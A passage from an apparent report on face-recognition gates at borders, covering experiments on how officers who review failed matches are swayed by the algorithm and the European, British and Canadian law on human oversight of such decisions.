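| Check the label | Mismatched | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Of these cases, a genuine pair labelled "different" is the most similar to a falsely rejected traveller at a desk. Students checking the labels accepted 66% of such pairs, compared with 74% when the label did not indicate a result, so the wrong label reduced acceptances by about eight in every hundred genuine pairs.

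In the third experiment, the researchers built trust in the labels by giving feedback at the start and showing no wrong labels until the last third of the test. Wrong labels then reduced accuracy more. Accuracy was 25 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones on genuine pairs, and 39 points lower on mismatched pairs.

Because most pairs showed the same person, "different" labels were wrong far more often than "same" labels. In each of the first two experiments, 39 of the 48 "different" labels were wrong (81%), compared with 3 of the 120 "same" labels. The researchers had told participants that most labels were correct, which was true overall but false for the "different" labels.

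A border officer is in a similar position, because even a gate that is highly accurate overall can be wrong about nearly everyone it rejects. If an agency tells its officers only the gates' overall accuracy, they will therefore trust failed matches too much.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) found a smaller effect among 376 adult volunteers in Maryland. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a verdict that supposedly came from a computer or another person. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

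| Verdict shown | Genuine pairs accepted | Mismatched pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The volunteers could still tell the faces apart about as well as before, but the degree of resemblance they required before accepting a pair had changed, as if an agency had moved the threshold on a gate. Even careful reviewers can show this kind of automation bias, so telling officers to look harder may not remove it.

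Human verdicts influenced the volunteers as much as the computer's did, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face (18%) than a computer's (8%). This matters when one officer passes a case to another, as at American airports, where officers in the booths can no longer override the machine. A second officer who hears the first one's opinion before looking at the traveller is not judging the match independently.

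The machine also has more influence when the comparison is difficult. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that covering part of the face increased the effect of the algorithm's answer. The comparison is also difficult when a traveller's face has changed since the passport photograph, so a failed match may count more against that traveller than against someone the camera caught in bad light.

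### Why aided reviewers do worse than the machine alone

Other experiments measured whether people match faces more accurately with a machine's help. Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five such experiments online with British adults in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and another 84 with an aid's answers, except for a control group, which judged both sets unaided. The software behind the aid got every pair right, so the researchers changed some of its answers to see whether people would notice the errors.

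*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports a similar test with 160 Americans. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people judged each pair of faces first, then saw the machine's answer and could change their own.

| Experiment | People alone | People with the aid | Aid alone |
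|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, "same" or "different" | 75.5% | 83.5% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, answer plus similarity score | 76.2% | 86.6% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, less accurate aid | 76.6% | 84.0% | 92.9% |
| Carragher and Hancock, very poor aid | 73.9% | 73.6% | 54.8% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 82.2% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Hua and colleagues | 65.3% | 78.9% | 92.3% |

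People with an accurate aid did better than people alone, but on average they never matched the aid. They overruled some of its correct answers and accepted some of its errors. When the aid that was 97.6% accurate gave a wrong answer, people's accuracy fell by about 5 percentage points on pairs showing the same person and 15 on pairs showing different people, though these figures come from only four pairs of faces.

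In a further experiment, Carragher and Hancock had the aid make some of its errors on easy pairs, which about nine in ten people or more had judged correctly without help. Accuracy still fell on those pairs. But the very poor aid did no measurable harm overall, even when people were not told how accurate it was, so they were not following every answer blindly.

Mueller and colleagues used software that was right about every pair of faces in their test, and told participants that it had scored over 99.9% on similar tests. No participant in their experiments scored 100%, although anyone could have done so by copying the software's answers.

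Border agencies still have a reason to keep the human reviewer, who can correct the machine's mistaken rejections. The aid's 97.6% accuracy is an average over all pairs, but the machine has already rejected everyone who reaches a desk after a failed match. For the genuine travellers among them, the machine's result is always wrong. Even a mediocre reviewer who accepts two-thirds of these genuine travellers does far better than leaving that result in place.

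### False matches at stricter settings

Reviewers can also check the machine's acceptances. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice when an algorithm has matched two strangers. The researchers used four commercial algorithms, all with false rejection rates of 1% or less on their images. For each algorithm, they searched a set of high-quality portraits for the pairs of strangers that the software rated most alike at three levels of security.

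The 801 reviewers had no training in comparing faces. Each judged 12 pairs selected with one of the algorithms: three pairs of strangers from each security level and three pairs showing the same person. They answered without a time limit, on a seven-point scale from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same.

| Security level | How often the algorithm matches strangers | Mismatched pairs that reviewers accepted |
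|---|---|---|
| Lower | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% |
| Medium | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | About 10% |
| Higher | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million | 21% |

The middle figure follows from the study's measures of how well reviewers told the pairs apart. Reviewers missed more false matches at the strictest level because when a strict algorithm still matches two strangers, they look very alike.

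The choice of algorithm mattered too. At the strictest level, the study's figures imply that reviewers accepted about 17% of the mismatched pairs from two of the algorithms and 29% from another. Edakoth and colleagues therefore recommend that, before buying an algorithm, agencies consider how easily people can catch its errors as well as how many it makes.

A stricter threshold still lets fewer impostors through overall. Suppose impostors make a million attempts. If the machine allows one false match in 1,000, about 1,000 attempts get past it, and reviewers who miss 9% of those let through about 90. If it allows one in 100,000, about ten get past it, and reviewers who miss 21% of those let through about two.

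An agency might instead loosen the threshold to reduce false rejections and rely on reviewers to catch the extra impostors. The study gives this some support, because even untrained people caught more than 90% of the false matches at the lowest level. But a reviewer would have to compare every accepted traveller's face with their photograph, which would use up most of the time automation saves.

The study provides little evidence about lockout, which comes from false rejections. The algorithms had correctly matched all of its genuine pairs, so none represented a traveller whom a gate had turned away. The reviewers accepted only 67% of these pairs, but this figure counts "not sure" as a rejection. They also saw three mismatched pairs for every genuine one, which may have made them more inclined to answer "different".

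The participants also did not see the machine's decision, so the experiment did not test automation bias. Edakoth and colleagues expect that reviewers who do see the decision may catch fewer false matches. The same bias could make a reviewer more likely to reject a genuine traveller after a failed match.

### The 20,000 people at the desk

The number of impostors matters as much as the reviewer's skill. Suppose a million travellers include 100 impostors, and a gate rejects 2% of genuine travellers and 99% of impostors. It then sends about 20,000 people to the desk, of whom 0.5% are impostors. The results below assume that the officers there make errors at the rates White and colleagues measured with live people in Sydney.

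| Stage | Genuine travellers | Impostors |
|---|---|---|
| Arrive at the gate | 999,900 | 100 |
| Go to the desk | 19,998 | 99 |
| Officer accepts the face | About 18,800 | About 14 |
| Officer doubts the face | About 1,200 | About 85 |

The officers correct 94% of the false rejections, but they also raise the number of impostors who get through from one, whom the gate accepted, to about 15. Of the people whose faces the officers doubt, 93% are genuine, because genuine travellers outnumber impostors at the desk by about 200 to one. So even when a machine and an officer have both failed to match a face, a mistake is by far the most likely explanation.

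Other experiments suggest that officers could doubt many more genuine travellers. In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, students rejected 34% of the genuine pairs that were labelled "different". At that rate, the officers would doubt about 6,800 people. At the 29.1% error rate found with older photographs in Sydney, they would doubt about 5,800.

The Sydney officers' 6% may be too low for a border desk, because the people a gate rejects are not typical travellers. Carragher and Hancock found that genuine pairs with low similarity scores from the software also tended to be harder for people to match (a correlation of 0.56). A traveller whose face has changed a great deal since the photograph may therefore fail with both the gate and the officer, so human review may help least the people who are rejected repeatedly for this reason. It should help more when a badly placed camera caused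 the rejection, because the officer can look at the traveller from the front.

People who seldom see an impostor, however, become readier to accept a face. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed about 25% of mismatched pairs when these made up half of the test, but nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. Howard and colleagues suggest that travel staff may get into the habit of overruling failed matches, because most have an innocent explanation.

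The officers' habit of accepting faces would help falsely rejected travellers, but it also makes security worse. In the example, officers who missed half of the impostors at the desk would let through about 50 instead of 14. None of the experiments here used a queue with as few as one impostor in 200 people, so it is unclear whether this habit or the machine's influence would be stronger.

### Choosing and training reviewers

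Testing staff and choosing those who match faces best is the most promising improvement. White and colleagues report that differences between people are large and persist when they repeat a test. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven "super-recognisers", people with exceptional ability to identify faces, scored 97% on a difficult matching test, compared with 90% for forensic examiners and 82% for students. The gap between the super-recognisers and the examiners was small enough to be due to chance.

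An agency would have to test people to find out how well they match faces, because asking them is not enough. Carragher and colleagues found no significant link between participants' confidence in their ability to match faces and their accuracy. Few officers will be exceptional, but an agency could assign its best ones to give doubtful cases a second look. In the example, these officers would see about 1,300 people per million travellers instead of 20,000.

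Carragher and colleagues also found that people who trusted the aid gained a median of 10 percentage points from it, compared with 6.25 for those who did not. That aid was right 95% of the time. At a desk for failed matches, the machine is nearly always wrong, so an agency would be unwise to select officers for their trust in it.

Training has had mixed results. Nearly all the Sydney officers had taken a short course that taught them to break the face into parts and compare each one, but they did no better than the public. Edakoth and colleagues cite other research in which attending to particular features helped beginners, so the training method may matter. White and colleagues report modest gains from telling people after each comparison whether they were right.

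Regular practice with face recognition software does not ensure accuracy. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, passport officers and students tried to find a person among the most similar faces that the software had retrieved from a database. Both groups made mistakes on about half of the lists, although the officers checked an average of 60 such lists a day at work. Trained specialist examiners did better. Border officers may face a similar task if contactless gates search a gallery and show them a list of possible matches.

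When fingerprints or other documents later settle who a traveller is, the border agency could tell the officer who judged the face whether the judgement was right. Officers would learn more about genuine travellers than about impostors this way, because nobody finds out about the impostors who get away. To give officers feedback on impostors too, the agency could send testers carrying other people's passports, as US border officials have already done.

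### Judging the face before seeing the result

Reviewers can avoid some of the machine's influence by making their own judgement first. Hua and colleagues tested this but let participants change their answers after seeing the machine's, and accuracy still fell when the machine was wrong. Those who had been guessing switched to the machine's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had been certain.

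They also changed their answers more often after seeing the faces for two seconds than after seeing them for ten. Accuracy on the pairs the machine got wrong fell in every condition, but there were too few of these pairs to show whether the shorter viewing time made the drop larger. Border officers usually have more time than this, but a long queue gives them a reason to hurry.

The reviewer's first judgement protects the traveller only if it affects the final decision. Carragher and Hancock discuss a method called fusion, in which the reviewer and the machine judge separately and a formula combines their answers, giving more weight to whichever has been more reliable in similar cases. Earlier studies found that fusion could be more accurate than either the person or the machine alone. The weights would need to reflect how reliable each is on people whom the gate has rejected, because using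 the machine's overall accuracy would give its failed matches too much weight.

In a simpler version for border desks, the officer would compare the face and record a judgement before reading the reason for the referral. This could work at British airports, where most people at the referrals desk are probably there for something other than a failed face match. It would not work at a desk that receives only failed matches, because the officer would already know the result.

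Officers should see the face before they read the traveller's file. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a criminal's face with three candidates. They attached incriminating background details or high confidence scores to some candidates at random. Participants rated those candidates as looking most like the criminal. A border officer who first reads about an old immigration problem could see less resemblance between a traveller and their passport photograph.

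Showing people a similarity score instead of just "no match" had little effect on accuracy in experiments by Carragher and Hancock and by Mueller and colleagues. But Mueller and colleagues found that people who saw only the machine's yes or no were overconfident about difficult pairs. A score could therefore help an officer recognise a close case and look for other evidence.

A colleague's opinion can help too. Howard and colleagues cite research in which pairs of people did better at matching faces than individuals, though no better than the better member of the pair. The colleague should look at the traveller before hearing what the first officer or the machine concluded.

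### What an officer has besides the photograph

The photo tests leave out most of what an officer can use at a desk. White and colleagues hid from the students whether their cards were valid, so that nervous behaviour would not give them away. A real impostor knows the passport is someone else's, and may look nervous or struggle to answer simple questions about the person in it. The officer can also ask a genuine traveller to take off their glasses, turn their head or explain a scar.

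Other evidence can settle many of the remaining cases. A driving licence may have a more recent photograph, and fingerprints can confirm an identity if the agency already has them. Suppose that after these checks and a few questions, officers accept 99% of genuine travellers but only 20% of impostors. Of the 1,200 genuine travellers and 85 impostors whose faces the officers doubted, 12 genuine travellers and 68 impostors would remain in doubt. These pass rates are invented to illustrate how much a good second source of evidence can help.

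The gain depends on the officer treating each check as separate evidence. A traveller whom the gate has just rejected may be nervous for that reason alone, and an officer who already doubts the face match may take the nervousness as confirmation. Questions also take time, and Hua and colleagues cite targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control. At a crowded desk, an officer may only have time to compare the face with the same old photograph that the gate failed to match.

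## What the law requires of the human decision

European law protects travellers from a machine's mistake mainly through the officer at the desk. Most of the relevant rules either require a human to make the final decision or restrict fully automated decisions. They give much less protection to a traveller whom a machine rejects but an officer later admits, because the strongest rights apply only once an officer refuses entry.

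### What a border guard must do at a gate

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/399 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the Schengen Borders Code, governs checks at the EU's external borders. Visitors whose crossings are recorded in the Entry/Exit System may complete the whole check at a kiosk only if their passport has a genuine chip with a readable photograph and they already have a file in the system or have just entered the data for one.

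The kiosk may not admit or refuse a visitor on its own. A border guard has to monitor the results and either authorise the crossing or refer the visitor to a guard for further checks. The supervising guard must refer the visitor if the results put the visitor's identity in question, if the visitor fails an entry condition, if no gate is available, or "in the case of doubt". The supervising guard may also refer a visitor for any other reason.

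The code does not specify how much attention the guard must give each result. If one guard supervises seven gates, the most Frontex advised for arrivals, and each gate handles a traveller every 20 seconds, the guard authorises 21 people a minute, or about one every three seconds. At that pace, the guard can respond to alarms but can hardly consider each case. EU law still formally requires a human to authorise every visitor's entry, whereas visitors to Britain can obtain leave to enter by walking through the gate.

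Countries must also design automated systems so that, "to the extent possible", everyone aged 12 or over can use them, and must provide enough staff to help. Guards must act proportionately and must not discriminate on grounds such as race, disability or age. A gate too narrow for a wheelchair is hard to reconcile with these duties, although the phrase "to the extent possible" gives the authorities a defence. The code sets no maximum wait and does not give travellers a claim of their own when there are too few staff.

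Providing biometric data is a condition of entry, so a visitor who refuses a required scan can be turned away. A visitor whose face or fingers the machine cannot read is in a different legal position, because the Entry/Exit System has fallbacks and exemptions for such cases. The officer has to tell the two apart, and could wrongly refuse entry by mistaking worn fingertips for a lack of cooperation.

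### Why an hour's delay brings no remedy

Only an authority with power under national law can refuse a visitor entry, and it must give the visitor a standard form stating its precise reasons. The visitor can appeal, and must receive details of where to find a representative. If the appeal succeeds, the country that refused entry must correct the visitor's record in the Entry/Exit System. But the refusal takes effect at once and an appeal does not suspend it, so most people would have to appeal from abroad.

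Suppose a gate rejects a Canadian visitor, and an hour later she reaches an officer who admits her. Nobody has refused her entry, so she gets no form or reasons and has nothing to appeal against. She therefore can't get her record corrected through a successful appeal, even if a poor photograph in her file caused the rejection and will cause another on her next trip. Under the code, the procedure worked as intended, because a guard resolved the doubt raised by the machine's rejection.

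A traveller has slightly more protection if the officer sends her for a thorough second-line check. European Union law requires guards to give her written information about the purpose and procedure of the check, in a language she can reasonably be expected to understand. She can also ask for the officers' names or service numbers. The information does not have to explain why the face match failed, and a traveller checked only at an ordinary desk isn't entitled to it.

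The procedure for refusals covers only entry, so a visitor who misses a flight home because a departure gate rejected her would have to seek compensation under national law. Visitors whom the Entry/Exit System wrongly shows as overstayers can rebut that presumption with any credible evidence, such as transport tickets, whether or not they have been refused entry. Michelle O'Gorman's stamps should have been enough at Faro. Once a visitor has rebutted the presumption, the authorities must record the missing exit.

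EU citizens have stronger rights of entry under free movement law. Before turning back a citizen who lacks the right documents, a country must give them every reasonable opportunity to prove their status in another way. A citizen whom a gate has falsely rejected is therefore very unlikely to be turned away, but has no more claim to an explanation for the delay than the Canadian visitor has.

One practical reason not to treat every referral as a formal decision is that writing reasons takes time. If it added one minute to a three-minute case, an officer could deal with 15 people an hour instead of 20, and the queue would grow. If the machine automatically printed a slip with the time and cause of the referral, it would take none of the officer's time.

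### Decisions that no human has made

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

A traveller at a closed gate would struggle to use the right in Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to solely automated decisions. An officer normally decides the case afterwards, so the outcome is not solely automated. A short delay is probably not a significant enough effect for the right to apply, though a missed flight or years of repeated rejections might be. Article 22 also permits automated decisions that EU or national law authorises, if that law includes suitable safeguards. Because the GDPR treats biometric data used to identify people as especially sensitive, the authorising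 law must also serve a substantial public interest, as border control very likely does.

Yang and colleagues use "automated decision-making" both for a gate that lets someone pass and for a computer's warning that an officer takes into account. Article 22 covers only decisions made without a human, so an agency could try to avoid it by adding an officer who approves whatever the computer produces.

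The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, made this harder in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of their score. SCHUFA would not reveal how it weighted the data, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no proper explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score and SCHUFA would not count as having decided anything.

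An officer who refused people whenever a face match failed would be in much the same position as that lender. The failed match might then count as the decision, with all the protections of Article 22. But the ruling was about a score that one company passed to another, and a court would still have to decide whether it also applies when the gate and the officer belong to the same agency. Officers who admit nearly everyone after a failed match are clearly not drawing strongly on the machine's result. The American procedure would be a closer case if a European country adopted it, because there a failed match determines what the officer in the booth must do. Even so, the immediate effect of a failed match is only a further check.

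Other data protection rights apply even when nobody has made a decision. People can ask an authority for the data it holds about them and have inaccurate data corrected. This is probably the most useful rule for a traveller who keeps failing the check because the record contains a wrong name or someone else's photograph. It helps less if the photograph is old or dark, since the authority can answer that it is an accurate picture of the right person. The authority can also withhold some data. In Britain, for example, the Home Office may do so where disclosure would be likely to harm immigration control.

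### The human review of passenger records

The Court of Justice gave a much fuller account of proper human review in *Ligue des droits humains*, its 2022 ruling on airline passenger records. EU countries run these records through automated checks before people travel, to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that the checks were wrong about at least five in every six people flagged.

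The court allowed the checks to continue only under strict conditions. Staff must review each match individually and by non-automated means. They need clear rules and objective criteria, so that they treat similar cases alike and do not discriminate, and they must document their work so that others can check whether it was lawful. If the reviewer and the computer disagree, the authorities must give priority to the reviewer's result.

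People must also be able to understand how the criteria and the programs work, so that they can decide whether to challenge the outcome in court. The judge must be able to examine the evidence and the criteria. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment process without human review, partly because it might be impossible to explain why such a system had picked someone out.

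This review takes place before the authorities act on the match. A passenger whom the computer wrongly flags and a reviewer clears may never know. A passport gate stops the traveller before any review, so even a perfect reviewer cannot prevent the delay. The ruling was about risk assessment rather than face matching, so it applies to gates by analogy at most, but the error rates are still useful to compare. The court required careful human review of a system that was wrong about at least five in six of the people it flagged, and a gate's failed matches are probably wrong far more often.

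### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the version of the GDPR that Britain kept after leaving the EU. Under the new wording, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling.

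The definition is similar to European data protection regulators' earlier interpretation of "solely". They had advised that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture is not enough. The 2025 Act makes a larger change by letting organisations make many more significant decisions automatically. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone.

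At Britain's gates, the definition fits visitors the gate lets through better than those it rejects. Leave to enter is a legal effect, and no officer has to authorise it. But a visitor who has just received six months' leave has little reason to complain. A visitor whom the gate rejects meets an officer who must complete a full set of checks, which is meaningful involvement by any ordinary standard.

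The difficult case would be an officer with so many referrals that they simply accept the machine's result. To judge such a case, a court would need to know, beyond the guidance, how often officers reached a different result from the machine and how long they took. The managers Neal's inspectors met in 2023 no longer received even a count of referrals by cause.

### Which checkpoints the AI Act covers

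The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. Its list of high-risk systems covers biometrics and border control, but most passport gates probably fall outside both categories.

The biometrics entry covers remote identification systems, which identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing them with a database. It expressly excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be. The border control entry covers systems for "detecting, recognising or identifying" people, except for verifying travel documents.

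| System | Probable status under the AI Act | Two-person confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Gate that compares a face with the passport chip | Not high-risk | No |
| Software that tests whether a passport is genuine | Not high-risk | No |
| Gate that searches a gallery while the traveller faces the camera | High-risk, as border identification | Probably not |
| Camera that identifies people as they walk past | High-risk, as remote identification | Yes, unless the border exception applies |
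| Software that scores travellers for security or migration risk | High-risk | No |

The first row is open to some argument. A court would probably exclude the gate, because the Act distinguishes verification from identification throughout, but a gate that compares a face with a single photograph could be said to "recognise" the traveller.

This division has some logic, because a wrong identification can attach a stranger's criminal record to an innocent person, while a failed verification usually only sends the traveller to a staffed desk. But it also means the Act's main duties do not apply to the gates that cause most false rejections. If an airport moves from passports to contactless gates, the face match there becomes high-risk even if it rejects fewer people.

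The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. The agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The law also bars anyone from acting on a remote identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can drop this requirement for border control, migration, asylum and law enforcement where they consider it disproportionate.

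Two-person confirmation would not help a traveller whom the system fails to find, because it applies only to acting on an identification. The Act's logging rules have the same gap. Remote identification systems must record the images that led to a match and who verified the result, but the specific list does not include failed searches, which send genuine travellers to the desk.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The new date for the listed high-risk uses is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

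Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers biometrics and migration. The EU's large databases have longer to comply. Under the original Article 111, reproduced on the web page *EU AI Act*, AI components put into service in those databases before August 2027 had until the end of 2030. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the amended article still has a separate provision for them. The Entry/Exit System is one of these databases, so its biometric searches could operate for several more years before the oversight rules apply to them.

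### The photographs in the Barre case

Canadian courts have had to decide what happens when a human makes the final decision but nobody will explain where the evidence came from. In *Barre*, the Federal Court (2022) considered the case of two women whom Canada had accepted as refugees from Somalia in 2017 and 2018. The government later asked the refugee tribunal to cancel their status, arguing that they were really two Kenyans who had arrived on study permits shortly before the women made their claims.

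Its evidence included charts comparing the women's photographs with the students'. The women suspected that the border agency had used software from Clearview AI, an American company, to search faces collected from the internet. They cited research on the errors such software makes with darker-skinned women. The government replied that there was no sign anyone had used Clearview, and that privacy law let it keep the details of its investigation secret.

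The tribunal accepted this. It reasoned that Clearview had stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020, so a law enforcement agency would certainly not have used it. It then looked at the photographs itself, found "great similarities", and cancelled both women's status.

Justice Go set the decision aside. The tribunal had not asked when the agency made the comparisons, which could have been before Clearview left Canada. The section of the Privacy Act that the tribunal relied on was about police work for provinces and did not fit the case. Invoking a law that protects personal information was also odd, because the government had already disclosed the students' personal information and was withholding only its method.

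The government argued that the women had seen the photographs and could respond to them. This is reasonable, since anyone can compare two pictures of a face, but how much the similarity proves also depends on how investigators found the pair. Suppose that one pair of strangers in 10,000 looks alike enough to convince a tribunal. If a tip leads investigators to compare a refugee with one particular student, a chance resemblance is very unlikely. If they instead search 500,000 photographs, they should expect to find about 50 strangers who look enough like the refugee. The tribunal could see the same two pictures in both cases, and it could not tell from them which method investigators had used.

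A software search would make this worse because it picks out the strangers whom people find hardest to tell apart, as it did in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment. The tribunal's own comparison therefore could not replace information about the search.

The tribunal had also given poor reasons. It did not explain which similarities it saw in one woman's photographs, or how they differed from features it thought common among people of her ethnic background. For the other woman, it admitted that it could not compare the ears and hair, then decided that the nose, mouth and eyes were the same. It ignored evidence that one student had emailed to defer her studies, and that officials had completed compliance reviews of the other, with entries as late as 2020. The court sent the case back to a new panel and declined to rule on who the women were.

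*Barre* did not establish that anyone had used face recognition. In *AI Facial Recognition Technology in the Canadian Immigration System*, Christian reads the judgment as accepting that someone had, and as agreeing with the women that the technology is unreliable pseudoscience. But the judge was reporting the women's argument, and wrote only that the method would matter "if" software had produced the comparisons. Even if an analyst had made them, the tribunal should have asked how. The border agency told Christian that it does not use face recognition in immigration enforcement.

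### Later Canadian rulings

The same court went further in 2024, in the case of a refugee named Ali. The government had told him that its investigators found his supposed match by a confidential "manual" technique. The tribunal accepted this assurance and added that "the method of gathering evidence is not relevant to the case", since the panel would compare the photographs itself. The Federal Court (2024) found this wrong and held that an unsworn assurance from the government's lawyer was not enough. Because Ali stood to lose his refugee status at once, and perhaps his permanent residence, with no right of appeal, fairness required the government to disclose the source of the photographs and how it had obtained and compared them.

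Ali's case also shows how a panel can neglect other evidence once it has decided that two faces match. Ali had pointed out that the student had a scar above the right eyebrow and that Ali did not, but the panel never mentioned the scar.

The protection has limits. In *Abdulle*, the Federal Court (2023) considered the case of a woman whose refugee status had been set aside because an appeal tribunal was not satisfied of her identity. Christian reports that the court rejected her argument about face recognition as speculation, partly because she had not asked the tribunal to order disclosure. A person without a good lawyer may not know to request disclosure.

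A tribunal also does not need an expert to compare faces. In *Said*, the Federal Court (2025) upheld the decision of a panel that had observed a woman for more than four hours at a video hearing and described the features it relied on, such as the shape of her eyes, jaw and chin. The panel also had evidence that did not depend on her face and could have exposed a mistaken comparison. She had admitted being Kenyan in text messages to her husband, and her refugee claim gave the same address as the supposed student's permit application.

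These cases are about refugee status, and the same principles would require much less disclosure when a traveller is only held for an hour at an airport desk. But a photograph taken at an airport on arrival can become evidence against the traveller years later. In Ali's case, an investigator listed the border agency's inspection kiosks among the possible sources of the photographs, and the Federal Court in *Barre* described another case in which the government relied on a picture from a kiosk at Toronto's Pearson airport.

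### Does human review protect people or excuse the machine?

Many legal scholars regard human review as a necessary safeguard. In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people need a way to challenge significant automated decisions, as they can challenge decisions by officials. A traveller with a new scar can explain it to an officer but not to a gate. Human review also makes it clearer whom to hold responsible.

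In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision would often protect people better than a right to a human one, because people also make mistakes and discriminate. His argument deserves serious consideration for face matching, because the best software is far more accurate than most officers. But even a more accurate gate will reject some travellers, and they will need another way through the border.

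Ben Green (2022) makes a different criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some ban solely automated decisions, some stress that officials can depart from the algorithm's advice, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect of them. They often follow bad advice and override good advice. The policies can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm and lets agencies and suppliers blame the overseer when the algorithm fails.

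Green would therefore require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it.

The criticism of human oversight applies less well to a border referral desk, because much of the evidence comes from people who must find occasional mistakes among mostly correct results. At the desk, nearly every failed match is a genuine traveller wrongly rejected. Abolishing it because officers are fallible would therefore harm far more genuine travellers than it helped.

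Green's point about legitimacy is harder to answer. The Home Office could keep its 2013 face-matching software for years without an obvious crisis because officers at Britain's referral desks could admit people the gates had turned away. An agency that counts only wrongful refusals of entry can consider the whole system accurate even though the same travellers have to queue for an officer on every trip.

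The staffed desk is worth keeping, but it is not a good reason to buy or keep bad software. An agency could gather the evidence Green demands fairly cheaply by asking volunteers with old photographs, facial scars or darker skin to use the gates, then recording how many the machine rejected, how many the officers cleared and how long that took.

### What a real review needs

The rules and rulings suggest that a human review needs five things to protect people: authority, information, time, independence and a record. None of the laws discussed here requires all five at an ordinary passport gate.

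The reviewer needs the authority to set aside the machine's result, as the Court of Justice required for passenger records. The reviewer's decision must also apply at later checkpoints, and travellers must be able to reach the reviewer. The technical-failure exception for CBP One users, for example, did not help anyone whom officers turned back at the port.

The officer needs to know why the machine rejected the traveller, how often such rejections prove wrong, and where the reference photograph came from. ILPA describes a woman with permanent residence in Britain whose digital immigration record displayed her husband's photograph. An officer comparing her face with that record would correctly see two different people but could draw the wrong conclusion about her. The Guardian reported in 2024 that errors in a Home Office database had left 76,000 people with wrong names, photographs or immigration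 status. Those affected have to report mistakes themselves and cannot speed up the correction.

None of these laws sets a minimum time for the review. The Schengen Borders Code's duty to provide sufficient staff is hard to enforce because nobody has defined "sufficient" in minutes. An agency could define it by publishing a maximum wait for referred travellers and opening another desk whenever waits exceed it. It would also have to track how long officers spend on each case, because they could otherwise meet the target by rushing reviews.

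An independent reviewer judges the evidence afresh. The AI Act's requirement that two people verify an identification separately is a good model, but two officers looking at the same screen would not really satisfy it. Complaints about repeated rejections need a reviewer from outside the team that runs the gates, because that team has an interest in finding that the gates work.

Finally, someone has to record what happened. The Federal Court could correct the tribunal in *Barre* because the tribunal had given reasons, however thin. A traveller whom an officer lets through after a failed match usually leaves with no record of it. A short record could include the time, the cause of the failure, the officer's finding and any correction to the photograph or file, and the traveller could keep a copy for the next border crossing.

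A record of failed matches could make a traveller look suspicious, especially if a risk-scoring system counted each failure against them, as Canada's does with customs offences. The record should therefore state that an officer confirmed the traveller's identity. The agency should keep it out of risk scores and delete it once it no longer helps to find the fault.
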